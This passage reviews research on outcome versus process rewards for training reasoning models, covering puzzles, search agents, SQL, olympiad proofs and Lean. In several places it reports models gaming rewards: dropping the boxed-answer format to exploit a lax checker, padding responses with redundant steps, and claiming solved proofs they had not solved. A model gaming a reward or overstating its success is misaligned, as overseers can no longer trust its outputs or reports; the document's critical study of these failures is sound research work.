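Training with GRPO also differs from learning from a fixed dataset, because the model generates new responses as it improves. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They found that outcome feedback is enough for efficient learning if the policies under consideration don't spread over too many different situations. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which outcome feedback needs exponentially more data than step feedback as the number of unknown reward parameters grows. This problem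 is an artificial worst case, and mathematics problems may not resemble it.

Theory therefore makes it plausible that outcome reward can do well without step labels, but it does not predict that step rewards will help less as models grow. Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding each step for the change in the chance of success preserves the best policy, while rewarding it for the chance itself can lead to a worse one. Singh and colleagues' reward used the change, so its losses came from compute and optimisation, which the theorem does not address.

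### Longer runs

Most of the collapses in earlier experiments happened within the first 400 updates, and some came only after hundreds of updates of apparently healthy training. A short comparison can therefore miss an exploit that would appear in a longer run. *ReCode*'s main experiment, with its outcome gate, lasted 1,600 updates. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training Qwen2.5-32B without a PRM for more than 10,000 updates, reaching 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 91.6 per cent on MATH-500. Batch sizes differ, so the number of updates is only a rough guide, but a hybrid that is stable for a few hundred updates has not been tested to a comparable extent.

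Longer training does not always favour outcome reward. PAPO's lead on Qwen2.5-7B grew late in training because the outcome-only model got worse. Longer training can also expose weaknesses in answer checkers. Singh and colleagues used a checker that looked for the answer in a marked box but accepted the last number in the response if there was no box. During training, their models gradually stopped using the box. A stricter checker prevented this without reducing accuracy.

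## Do the gains carry over outside mathematics?

Mathematics suits step scores unusually well because its answers are short and easy to check, its solutions divide fairly naturally into steps, and most PRMs were trained on such solutions. Programming is the main exception so far, with Fan and colleagues' outcome gate beating outcome reward by 3.6 points on average. For logic puzzles, document search and database queries, researchers have had to build a new step score for each task. Most report gains, but few changed only the reward. One team tried many process rewards and found none that worked.

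### Logic puzzles with an exact checker

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, trained a model with 107 million parameters from scratch on generated stories. People in the stories give, lend, sell, break and repair objects, and some of them are relatives. The model answers four kinds of question:

- **Deductive.** Who owns the ivory chess piece after all these events?
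- **Abductive.** One event or starting fact is missing from the story. What was it?
- **Inductive.** Which family relationship do these examples have in common?
- **Analogy.** Agnes is to Andrea as Edward is to whom?

A program turns the model's solution into a structured trace and compares it with the reference. On a deductive question, the object's owner, holder and condition must match after every event, with no step missing or added. P is 1 if the whole trace matches and 0 otherwise. The reward is

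R = λ·P + (1 − λ) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

This is an outcome gate with an adjustable process weight λ, ranging from plain outcome reward at λ = 0 to a strict gate at λ = 1. Zhu and colleagues tried six values of λ on two mixtures of training problems. With outcome reward alone, the model did worse on abductive questions than it had before reinforcement learning. Setting λ to 0.2 was enough to reverse this decline in both mixtures. Gains on deductive questions peaked at λ = 0.8. Gains on inductive and analogy questions stayed positive but showed no clear trend. The paper shows these results only in a chart, and each comes from a single training run.

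The way GRPO computes advantages helps explain why such a small weight mattered. When every answer in a group is right but only some traces match, outcome reward alone gives no training signal, but adding the process reward with a λ of 0.2 separates the rollouts as strongly as a λ of 0.8. The size of λ matters only when the group also contains wrong answers. The table shows the advantages in a group of six, with two rollouts of each kind.

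| Process weight λ | Right answer, matching trace | Right answer, other trace | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| 0.2 | +0.93 | +0.46 | −1.39 |
| 0.8 | +1.39 | −0.46 | −0.93 |
| 1 | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The result is less clear than it looks because a solution counts as correct only if its trace matches too, as in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's test of a strict gate. Some of the abductive decline could therefore come from solutions whose answers were still right but whose traces no longer followed the reference format.

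Process reward also did not make abductive skill carry over to new levels of difficulty. In their main experiments, which used a process weight of 0.8, Zhu and colleagues trained models on ten mixtures and tested each model on difficulty levels its mixture had left out. For six of the mixtures, the model was less likely than before reinforcement learning to find at least one correct abductive solution in 128 attempts. The largest drop was 17.9 points, for a mixture that left out the easiest problems.

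### Similar puzzles on which every process reward failed

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) reports much less success on similar puzzles. In one dataset, the model has to find the price of one dish from statements such as "a bbq rib costs 288 dollars less than seven ice cream sundaes". In the other, it has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a chain of if-then rules. About half of the questions have no valid derivation, and when a price question has none, the right response is "Unknown".

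The researchers trained three Qwen models with between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters. With outcome reward alone, all three learned to answer "Unknown" to every price question, which scored exactly 50 per cent. The researchers then tried a wide range of process rewards. They divided the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit step tags, and scored it using a language-model judge, rule-based matching of intermediate values, or the model's own uncertainty. They also varied whether the reasoning received its own reward or a weighted mixture of process and outcome reward. None of these methods gave a useful learning signal for any model on either dataset. The paper reports no accuracy figures for these attempts, so readers can't tell how badly each one failed or how well the researchers tuned it.

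The models' starting points probably explain more of the difference in results than judge errors do. Zhu and colleagues' model had already learned the stories and the solution format from 3.2 million generated examples. Before reinforcement learning, it correctly solved 42 per cent of one set of deductive problems that were longer than any in that pre-training. The three Qwen models solved at most 0.7 per cent of the answerable price questions. At that rate, a group of five rollouts contains a right answer only about 3.5 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues also had an exact checker, whereas language-model judges make mistakes, but those mistakes can't fully explain the difference because matching intermediate values by rule failed too.

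Step scores ought to be most useful when right answers are this rare. One possible reason they weren't is that, under a weighted sum, a model can work out the first few prices, collect the process reward, and still guess "Unknown", which is right half of the time. Working out more of the chain raises the outcome reward only if the model gets the whole chain right, and the chains had 5 to 14 links. An outcome gate would not have helped much either, because it gives no reward for partial progress.

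ANCHOR, the method that did work, uses the same reference steps differently, adding the reference solution to each group as a sixth rollout. If the model's own five rollouts are all wrong, a simple 0-or-1 reward gives the reference an advantage of +2.24 and each of the others −0.45, so the model learns something from every question. On the price questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 99.3 per cent with ANCHOR, compared with 66.5 per cent when it only imitated reference solutions. The reference steps clearly contained useful information, but they helped as an example for the model to learn from rather than as a way to score its solutions.

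Even that information was not always necessary. When the researchers started with easier price questions and used only outcome reward, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 97.1 per cent and the 3-billion-parameter model reached 94.1 per cent, but the smallest model stayed at 50 per cent. The two larger models had originally failed largely because they started with questions that were too hard.

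### Searching for evidence

A search agent has to decide what to look up, which passages to use and when to answer. In *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make these decisions on questions about facts, many of which need evidence from several documents. Each search query, extraction of evidence or final answer counts as a step. To score a step, GPT-4o continues from it k times, and the score is

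Q = (1/k) · Σᵢ vᵢ · α^(nᵢ),

where vᵢ measures how closely the answer in continuation i matches the reference, nᵢ is its number of steps, and α is at most 1. A value of α below 1 favours shorter searches. The scores are value labels, since they come entirely from final answers.

The researchers used the scores to build 13,289 pairs, each with a better and a worse next step. They trained the model, which they call ReasonRAG, by direct preference optimisation, which makes the better step more probable relative to the worse one and needs no new rollouts. The table gives averages over five test sets. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference, and F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

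| Training | Questions | Exact match, % | F1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.0 | 32.8 |
| Imitation of the preferred steps | 5,000 | 23.9 | 32.0 |
| Outcome reward | 5,000 | 21.3 | 28.9 |
| Outcome reward | 10,000 | 32.0 | 39.9 |
| Outcome reward (Search-R1, an earlier agent) | 90,000 | 32.8 | 40.7 |
| Step preferences (ReasonRAG) | 5,000 | 34.4 | 42.3 |

The paper presents this as evidence that process supervision needs far less data, but the number of questions is a poor measure of how much data each method used. The researchers began with 9,000 questions, of which 4,603 remained after filtering, and GPT-4o explored many possible searches for each, while the outcome-trained models learned only from their own attempts. The paper also reports that ReasonRAG needed fewer GPU hours than Search-R1, but that comparison covers only the four GPUs used for training and leaves out the computation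 GPT-4o required.

The outcome run with 5,000 questions is also a weak baseline. It left the model slightly worse than before training, and doubling the number of questions raised exact match by more than 10 points. That jump could mean the shorter run was unstable or had too few updates. The run with 10,000 questions is a better comparison, and ReasonRAG beat it by 2.4 points.

Even those two runs differ in the training algorithm and in who wrote the responses. Copying a stronger model does not seem to explain the gain by itself, because imitating GPT-4o's preferred steps raised exact match by only 1.9 points. Learning from the contrast between good and bad steps evidently helped. To find out whether scoring individual steps was necessary, the researchers would also have needed to train on pairs of complete GPT-4o responses, labelled only by their final answers.

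The preference for short searches can also make the model less accurate. Suppose α is 0.9, and the model can either answer from memory in one step, with a 70 per cent chance of being right, or search and answer in three steps, with an 85 per cent chance. The scores are 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63 and 0.85 × 0.9³ = 0.62, so training would favour the less accurate choice.

*ProRAG* (2026) uses reinforcement learning only in its final stage, where the step rewards come from a PRM trained with tree search. This design is closer to the hybrids used in mathematics.

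### Database queries

Text-to-SQL systems turn questions in ordinary language into queries in SQL, the standard database language. A program can easily check the outcome by running the query and comparing its result with that of a reference query. In *Reward-SQL* (2025), Zhang, Fan and colleagues make the steps executable too. Their model builds a long query from short named subqueries and sees the result of each before writing the next. A PRM trained on sampled continuations scores the steps, and the model receives the sum of the process and outcome rewards.

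On BIRD, a test with large and realistic databases, the full system was right 70.3 per cent of the time. The same base model, Qwen3-8B, reached 63.0 per cent after GRPO with outcome reward alone. But this baseline wrote its whole query in one pass, while the full system received intermediate results. The full system was also trained on about 52,000 worked examples written by a stronger model, and by default it used process scores to choose among eight candidates at test time. Any of these differences could account for part of the 7.3-point gap.

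When asked for the cricketers with the highest average runs per match, the baseline joined an unnecessary table, which duplicated the run counts. A model given this intermediate result might have detected the duplicates, whatever reward it was trained on.

Extra steps can still raise the process reward, as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The formula takes a weighted average of all the scores so far after each step, then adds up these averages.

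Zhang, Fan and colleagues try to discount redundant steps by giving less weight to steps at which the model was uncertain, but the model still has an incentive to add them. Suppose three steps score 0.9 each, which gives a process reward of 2.7. A fourth step with a weight of zero leaves the average at 0.9, but the formula adds that average once for every step, so the process reward rises to 3.6. The researchers found redundant steps in 184 of the 500 worked examples they inspected.

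The final accuracy suggests that training did not collapse as it did for Gao and colleagues. One likely reason is that every step has to be a subquery, which is harder to produce endlessly than a line of empty text. The model had also learned from examples that averaged 3.3 steps and had at most nine. *CAPER* (2026), another text-to-SQL method, also uses raw step scores as additive rewards, but aligns its steps with the clauses of the query.

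### When no program can check the answer

Many questions about texts or medicine have a reference answer, but no simple program can recognise every correct wording of it. *P2S* (2026) scores reasoning steps on such questions without a PRM. It builds a reference chain of reasoning and measures how probable the rest of that chain becomes after each step the model writes. The method can add this score to any outcome reward, and the paper reports improvements over outcome-based methods on reading comprehension and medical questions. The score depends heavily on the reference, so a valid argument that takes another route can receive a low score because it makes the rest of the reference chain less probable.

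Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) address unreliable answer checking differently in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. Their method, HERO, combines a rule-based verifier with a reward model that scores the whole response. HERO does not score individual steps, so its results are not evidence for process rewards, but they are relevant to how any learned score should be used in the reward. HERO rescales the learned scores into two separate bands, a low one for responses the verifier rejects and a high one for those it accepts. If the bands run from −0.1 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1.1, for example, the highest-scoring rejected response still receives 0.8 less than the lowest-scoring accepted one.

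The paper reports that HERO does better than training with the verifier or the reward model alone, including on problems whose answers are hard to verify. This supports the idea behind PROGRS and the gates, that a learned score should rank responses within the verifier's categories and never override them. Unlike a gate, HERO also provides a training signal when every answer is wrong.

The bands leave two problems. If the verifier rejects a correct answer because of its unusual form, the learned score cannot move it into the upper band. If all answers in a group fall into the same band, standard GRPO magnifies small differences in their learned scores.

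### Choosing answers in fourteen domains

The widest comparison of reward models outside mathematics used them to select answers, not to train models. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee et al., 2025) compared ORMs and PRMs in fourteen domains, with one version of each that outputs only a score and another that writes out a judgment first. The score-only ORM and PRM performed about equally well. The ORM that writes judgments was the most reliable of the four overall, and the PRM that writes them was not competitive.

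Lee and colleagues give two main reasons. Their PRMs learned from a language model's step labels, so they inherited its mistakes. PRMs also combine many judgments into one score, and errors accumulate as the reasoning gets longer, much as they do in a strict gate.

Long traces cause particular trouble when they contain corrections. Suppose a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54, corrects the mistake a few lines later, and reaches the right answer. A PRM that rates each solution by its worst step will still penalize this one for the 54, but an ORM scores the solution as a whole and can take the correction into account.

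Lee and colleagues' result is compatible with OpenAI's earlier finding that a PRM selected solutions better than an ORM on chemistry and physics exams as well as in mathematics. OpenAI's PRM had learned from human labels, and the generator wrote short solutions with little backtracking. But the new result is a bad sign for training with automatically labelled PRMs in new domains, since selecting solutions is an easier test for a PRM than guiding training.

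### What limits the transfer

According to the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, many reward models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. Several causes could explain why hybrids struggle outside mathematics. We can roughly check each one using the four training experiments with known step signals.

| Task | How the steps are divided | Source of the step score | Compared with outcome reward |
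|---|---|---|---|
| Story puzzles | Fixed trace format | Exact match with the reference | Better on abductive and deductive questions, but the test also checks the trace |
| Price and if-then puzzles | Sentences, line breaks or tags | Judge, matched values or uncertainty | No useful signal |
| Document search | Query, evidence, answer | Continuations by GPT-4o | 2.4 points better with half the questions, but a different algorithm |
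| Database queries | Executable subqueries | PRM trained on sampled continuations | 7.3 points better, but with several other changes |

DeepSeek gave up on PRMs partly because step boundaries were unclear. The three experiments with gains all had natural boundaries, which fits this explanation. But clear boundaries are not enough. Process rewards failed on the price puzzles even though the prompt required the models to put each step inside tags and derive exactly one price in it.

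Noisy labels only partly explain why results differ between tasks. Document search improved even though its labels came from sampled continuations, which can give a bad step a good score, while exact matching of values failed on the price puzzles. Noise probably does more harm when a PRM has to judge long traces, as in Lee and colleagues' comparison, than it does on the database queries, which averaged only about three steps.

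Having several valid routes to an answer is a problem mainly for methods that compare a solution with a reference. Zhu and colleagues' checker accepts only one trace format, which is reasonable for a model that has never seen another format but less suitable for judging other models. Given three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 26.5 per cent on the abductive questions, only three points more than one of the 107-million-parameter models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that current models are weak at reasoning backwards, but the checker would also reject a solution that found the missing event without reconstructing every earlier state in the required order. Sampled continuations avoid this problem because they give credit to any route that leads to a correct answer. The existence of several valid routes can't explain the failure on the price puzzles, since each dish has only one correct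 price.

Step scorers trained on mathematics could keep the gains from carrying over, but none of the four experiments tested one. When a learned or sampled step score worked, researchers had built it from data for the same task. The closest evidence is a test in the opposite direction, in which Fan and colleagues' scorer, trained only on reasoning about code, added nothing on MATH-500. If each domain needs its own scorer, a hybrid loses much of its convenience compared with outcome reward. Liu, Dhole and colleagues raised the same objection after their failed attempts. Even when a step reward seemed plausible, the one for prices differed substantially from the one for if-then rules.

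## What changes when the reasoning itself is the product, as in proofs?

A problem that asks for a proof states the conclusion to be proved. For example, the first question of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) gives a property of the digits of certain powers and asks for a proof that it holds. Every response ends with the same statement, so only the argument can be right or wrong, and a program can't grade it by comparing a final answer with a key. Other olympiad questions also ask for an answer, but most of the marks are for proving it.

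When the reasoning is the product, judging the reasoning measures the outcome. A *proof-graded* reward is a judge's score for the whole argument, and an *answer-graded* reward comes from checking a final answer.

### How models trained on answers did on proofs

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six USAMO problems, four times each. Two experts graded each solution out of 7, for a maximum total of 42. The researchers also had three language models grade the same solutions, using a marking scheme and a correct solution. The table shows the average totals for seven of the eleven models, as graded by the experts and by two of the three language models.

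| Model | Human graders | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

Human graders gave the other four models scores between 1.2 and 2.0. The original R1 got less than 5 per cent of the marks, although R1-Zero, its outcome-trained relative, had solved 77.9 per cent of AIME 2024. Three of the top four models were released after the problems became public, so they may have had an advantage.

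Some failures looked like habits from training that graded only the final answer. On a question whose answer was all even numbers, the model QwQ found this but then put only 2 in a box, the format that answer checkers look for. Models also tested small cases and claimed the pattern held in general, which often works when only the answer is graded. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

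The automatic grades were too inaccurate to use directly as a reward. o3-mini gave its own solutions about 22 times as many points as the experts did, and it scored the original R1 higher than the much better May version.

USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so we can't tell how much of the drop in scores comes from having to write proofs. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, report a more informative comparison between two models of similar size, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and their own SU-01, which they trained partly on proofs. The models scored nearly the same on a set of olympiad questions with checkable answers, at 78.0 per cent for Qwen and 77.5 per cent for SU-01. On a related set of proofs, Qwen scored 23.1 per cent and SU-01 scored 57.6 per cent.

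Proof scores have since risen quickly. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Under expert grading, SU-01 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2026 USAMO, matching the best of 340 human competitors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that entered the 2026 IMO, where the official graders gave it 30 points, one more than the gold-medal cutoff.

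Part of this progress comes from computation at test time. SU-01 reached 35 points by repeatedly checking and revising its proofs, but an automatic grader gave it only 15 for single attempts. The NVIDIA system generated 2.31 billion tokens for six problems.

### Training a prover against a verifier

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave one of the most detailed accounts of proof-graded training in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They first trained a grader, the *verifier*, to list a proof's problems and score it without a reference solution. For training data, they collected 17,503 competition problems, had an existing model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the experts' score.

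This is an outcome reward for grading, with the usual weakness that a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 because of an error it invented gets the same reward as one that finds the real error. Experts therefore rated the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a *meta-verifier* on these ratings to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, which amounts to an outcome gate on grading.

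Next, they trained the *prover*, which writes a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. Its reward is

R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's score for its own proof, and m is the rating of its self-assessment. A badly formatted response gets nothing. The table assumes that m is 1, although a false claim of success would probably get a lower rating.

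| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

With these weights, the reward for honesty never lifts a worse proof above a better one. A proof that scores 0 earns at most 0.24, one that scores 0.5 earns between 0.38 and 0.62, and one that scores 1 earns at least 0.76. HERO's bands limit a learned score in the same way. When every proof in a group fails, the prover can still learn to admit the failure. But GRPO reinforces the whole response, so the failed proof becomes more probable along with the admission.

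As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labels. The researchers had the verifier analyse each new proof many times. If a single analysis finds a subtle flaw 10 per cent of the time, at least one of 32 independent analyses will find it 97 per cent of the time. The researchers kept a criticism only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If there were no confirmed problems, it got a score of 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

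With up to 16 rounds of search and revision, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs.

It is much less clear which parts of the method produced these results. Shao and colleagues report a before-and-after comparison only for the meta-verifier. Adding it raised the average quality of the verifier's criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. But the meta-verifier rated that quality, and the researchers had trained the verifier to raise those ratings. Shao and colleagues report no version without the self-assessment reward or the automatic labels, and no answer-graded version of the same model. Moshkov and colleagues later used a similar reward without the self-assessment part, and their model still improved,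 but they did not train a version with self-assessment for comparison.

### Errors that every grader shares

A proof-graded reward is only as good as the grader. Moshkov and colleagues tested theirs on 300 proofs, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. Two NVIDIA models gave eight verdicts each, and a jury of three models from other companies supplied the reference grades. The stricter the rule for accepting a proof, the more correct proofs it rejected:

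| Full-mark verdicts required | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The NVIDIA system used the strictest rule to decide when to stop searching. In that use, rejecting a correct proof only prolongs the search, because the proof stays among the candidates. As a training reward, the same rule would treat most of the correct proofs in this sample as failures.

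As with the CoT-Pass@K judges, repeated judging doesn't catch every error. One accepted proof got full marks in all 24 verdicts from three NVIDIA models, even though it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. At the 2026 IMO, the system's own verifier and the outside jury both scored it at about 32 points. The two-point difference from the official score came entirely from two problems on which the human graders awarded one point each. DeepSeek's automatic labels face the same risk, since a proof gets a label of 1 if no analysis finds its flaw.

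*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites a case in which repeated revision settled on a wrong proof that both the solver and its grader rated as essentially correct. Experts remain the main safeguard, according to *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), but they are too expensive to grade every rollout in training.

### Answer-graded and proof-graded training on one model

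We found no study of ordinary written proofs that compares copies of one model trained on answers, on proofs and on both, with everything else equal. The closest results come from training in stages. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 338,000 worked examples, including proofs and corrections of proofs. They then trained it with rewards based on grading its answers, and finally with a reward from DeepSeekMath-V2 based on grading its proofs.

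| After this stage | Final answers, % | Easier proofs, % | Harder proofs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| Answer-graded training | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| Proof-graded training | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |

Answer-graded training raised the proof scores by 19.1 and 10.4 points, so skill at finding answers carried over to proofs once the model had learned how to write them. The proof-graded stage helped almost only on the harder proofs, where its gain equaled about four full solutions out of 30. That stage also added new problems, had the model revise its failed attempts, and replayed rare successes. Any of these changes, or the extra training, could have produced the gain.

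In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using a grader that scored each proof from 0 to 7 against a rubric for that problem. Fine-tuning on proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2 had already raised the score on one proof benchmark from 20.4 to 39.5 per cent, and reinforcement learning barely changed it (40.0). On another proof benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the score from 33.3 to 44.9 per cent. Accuracy on final-answer questions also rose, from 57.5 to 67.5 per cent, although the training included no answer-only questions. Because each kind of training improves the other skill, measuring what the proof grades add would require comparison with a separate answer-graded run, which Qu and colleagues do not report.

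An experienced evaluator from the team assessed the writing in the model's proofs, a check that is rare in studies of process rewards. The evaluator found the proofs well structured and easy to follow, and saw no clear sign that the model was exploiting the grader. But this evaluator read only a sample and compared it with proofs from other small models, so the readability may come as much from the fine-tuning as from the reward.

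### Proofs that software can check

The comparison missing for written proofs exists for formal ones. Lean is a programming language in which a proof consists of commands called *tactics*, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Lean checks every tactic and accepts the proof only if nothing remains to be proved. A valid step passes however unusual it looks, so a strict gate doesn't become harsher as proofs get longer. A time limit can still cause valid proofs to be rejected. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, got their worst results with a limit of five seconds, which even fairly simple proofs often exceeded.

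They trained two 7-billion-parameter provers with GRPO, using rewards based on Lean's check of the whole proof, its checks of individual tactics, or both. In a successful proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed one, tactics before the first error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1. The method subtracts the group's success rate from each tactic's score and applies the result only to the tactic's first token, which names the command. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within 64 attempts on the MiniF2F and ProofNet benchmarks.

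| Reward | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 17.7 |
| Whole proof | 57.9 | 19.0 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Tactics | 56.8 | 17.9 | 57.8 | 17.6 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 | 57.8 | 18.5 |

Using both rewards beat the whole-proof reward in three of the four columns, by 0.4 to 1.3 points, and tied in the other. These gains are small given that the step labels contain no errors. One reason may be that the scores differ little between steps. If half of a group's proofs succeed, a sound tactic in a failed proof gets −0.55 and a faulty one gets −0.60.

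An ablation removed even that difference by giving every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty. STP-Lean then solved 58.7 per cent of MiniF2F, 0.8 points more than with the whole-proof reward, so much of the gain on MiniF2F may come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic. On ProofNet, however, the score fell to 18.1 per cent, so distinguishing between tactics in a failed proof may matter on some problems.

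Exact checking also gives no useful reward on hard problems when every attempt fails. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could supply one by judging the quality of formal proofs. General-purpose frontier models scored up to 59.8 per cent, while models specialised in writing such proofs did worst, at 24.4 per cent.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who translates a claim about differences without declaring the numbers to be integers may therefore prove a different theorem. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Researchers often use language models for the translation, and checking it still requires a judge who understands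 both the original and the formal version. Lean also lets authors leave a marked placeholder where a proof is missing, so a training program has to rule out such shortcuts. The reward in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) requires proofs to contain no prohibited constructs.

A formal proof can also be hard to learn from. In one of Kim and Yun's examples, the prover shows that x is less than 45/8 by using nlinarith, a tactic that searches for a combination of known inequalities that gives the result. Lean confirms that the bound holds, but a reader sees only the tactic's name and the facts supplied to it, and still has to work out why those facts are enough.
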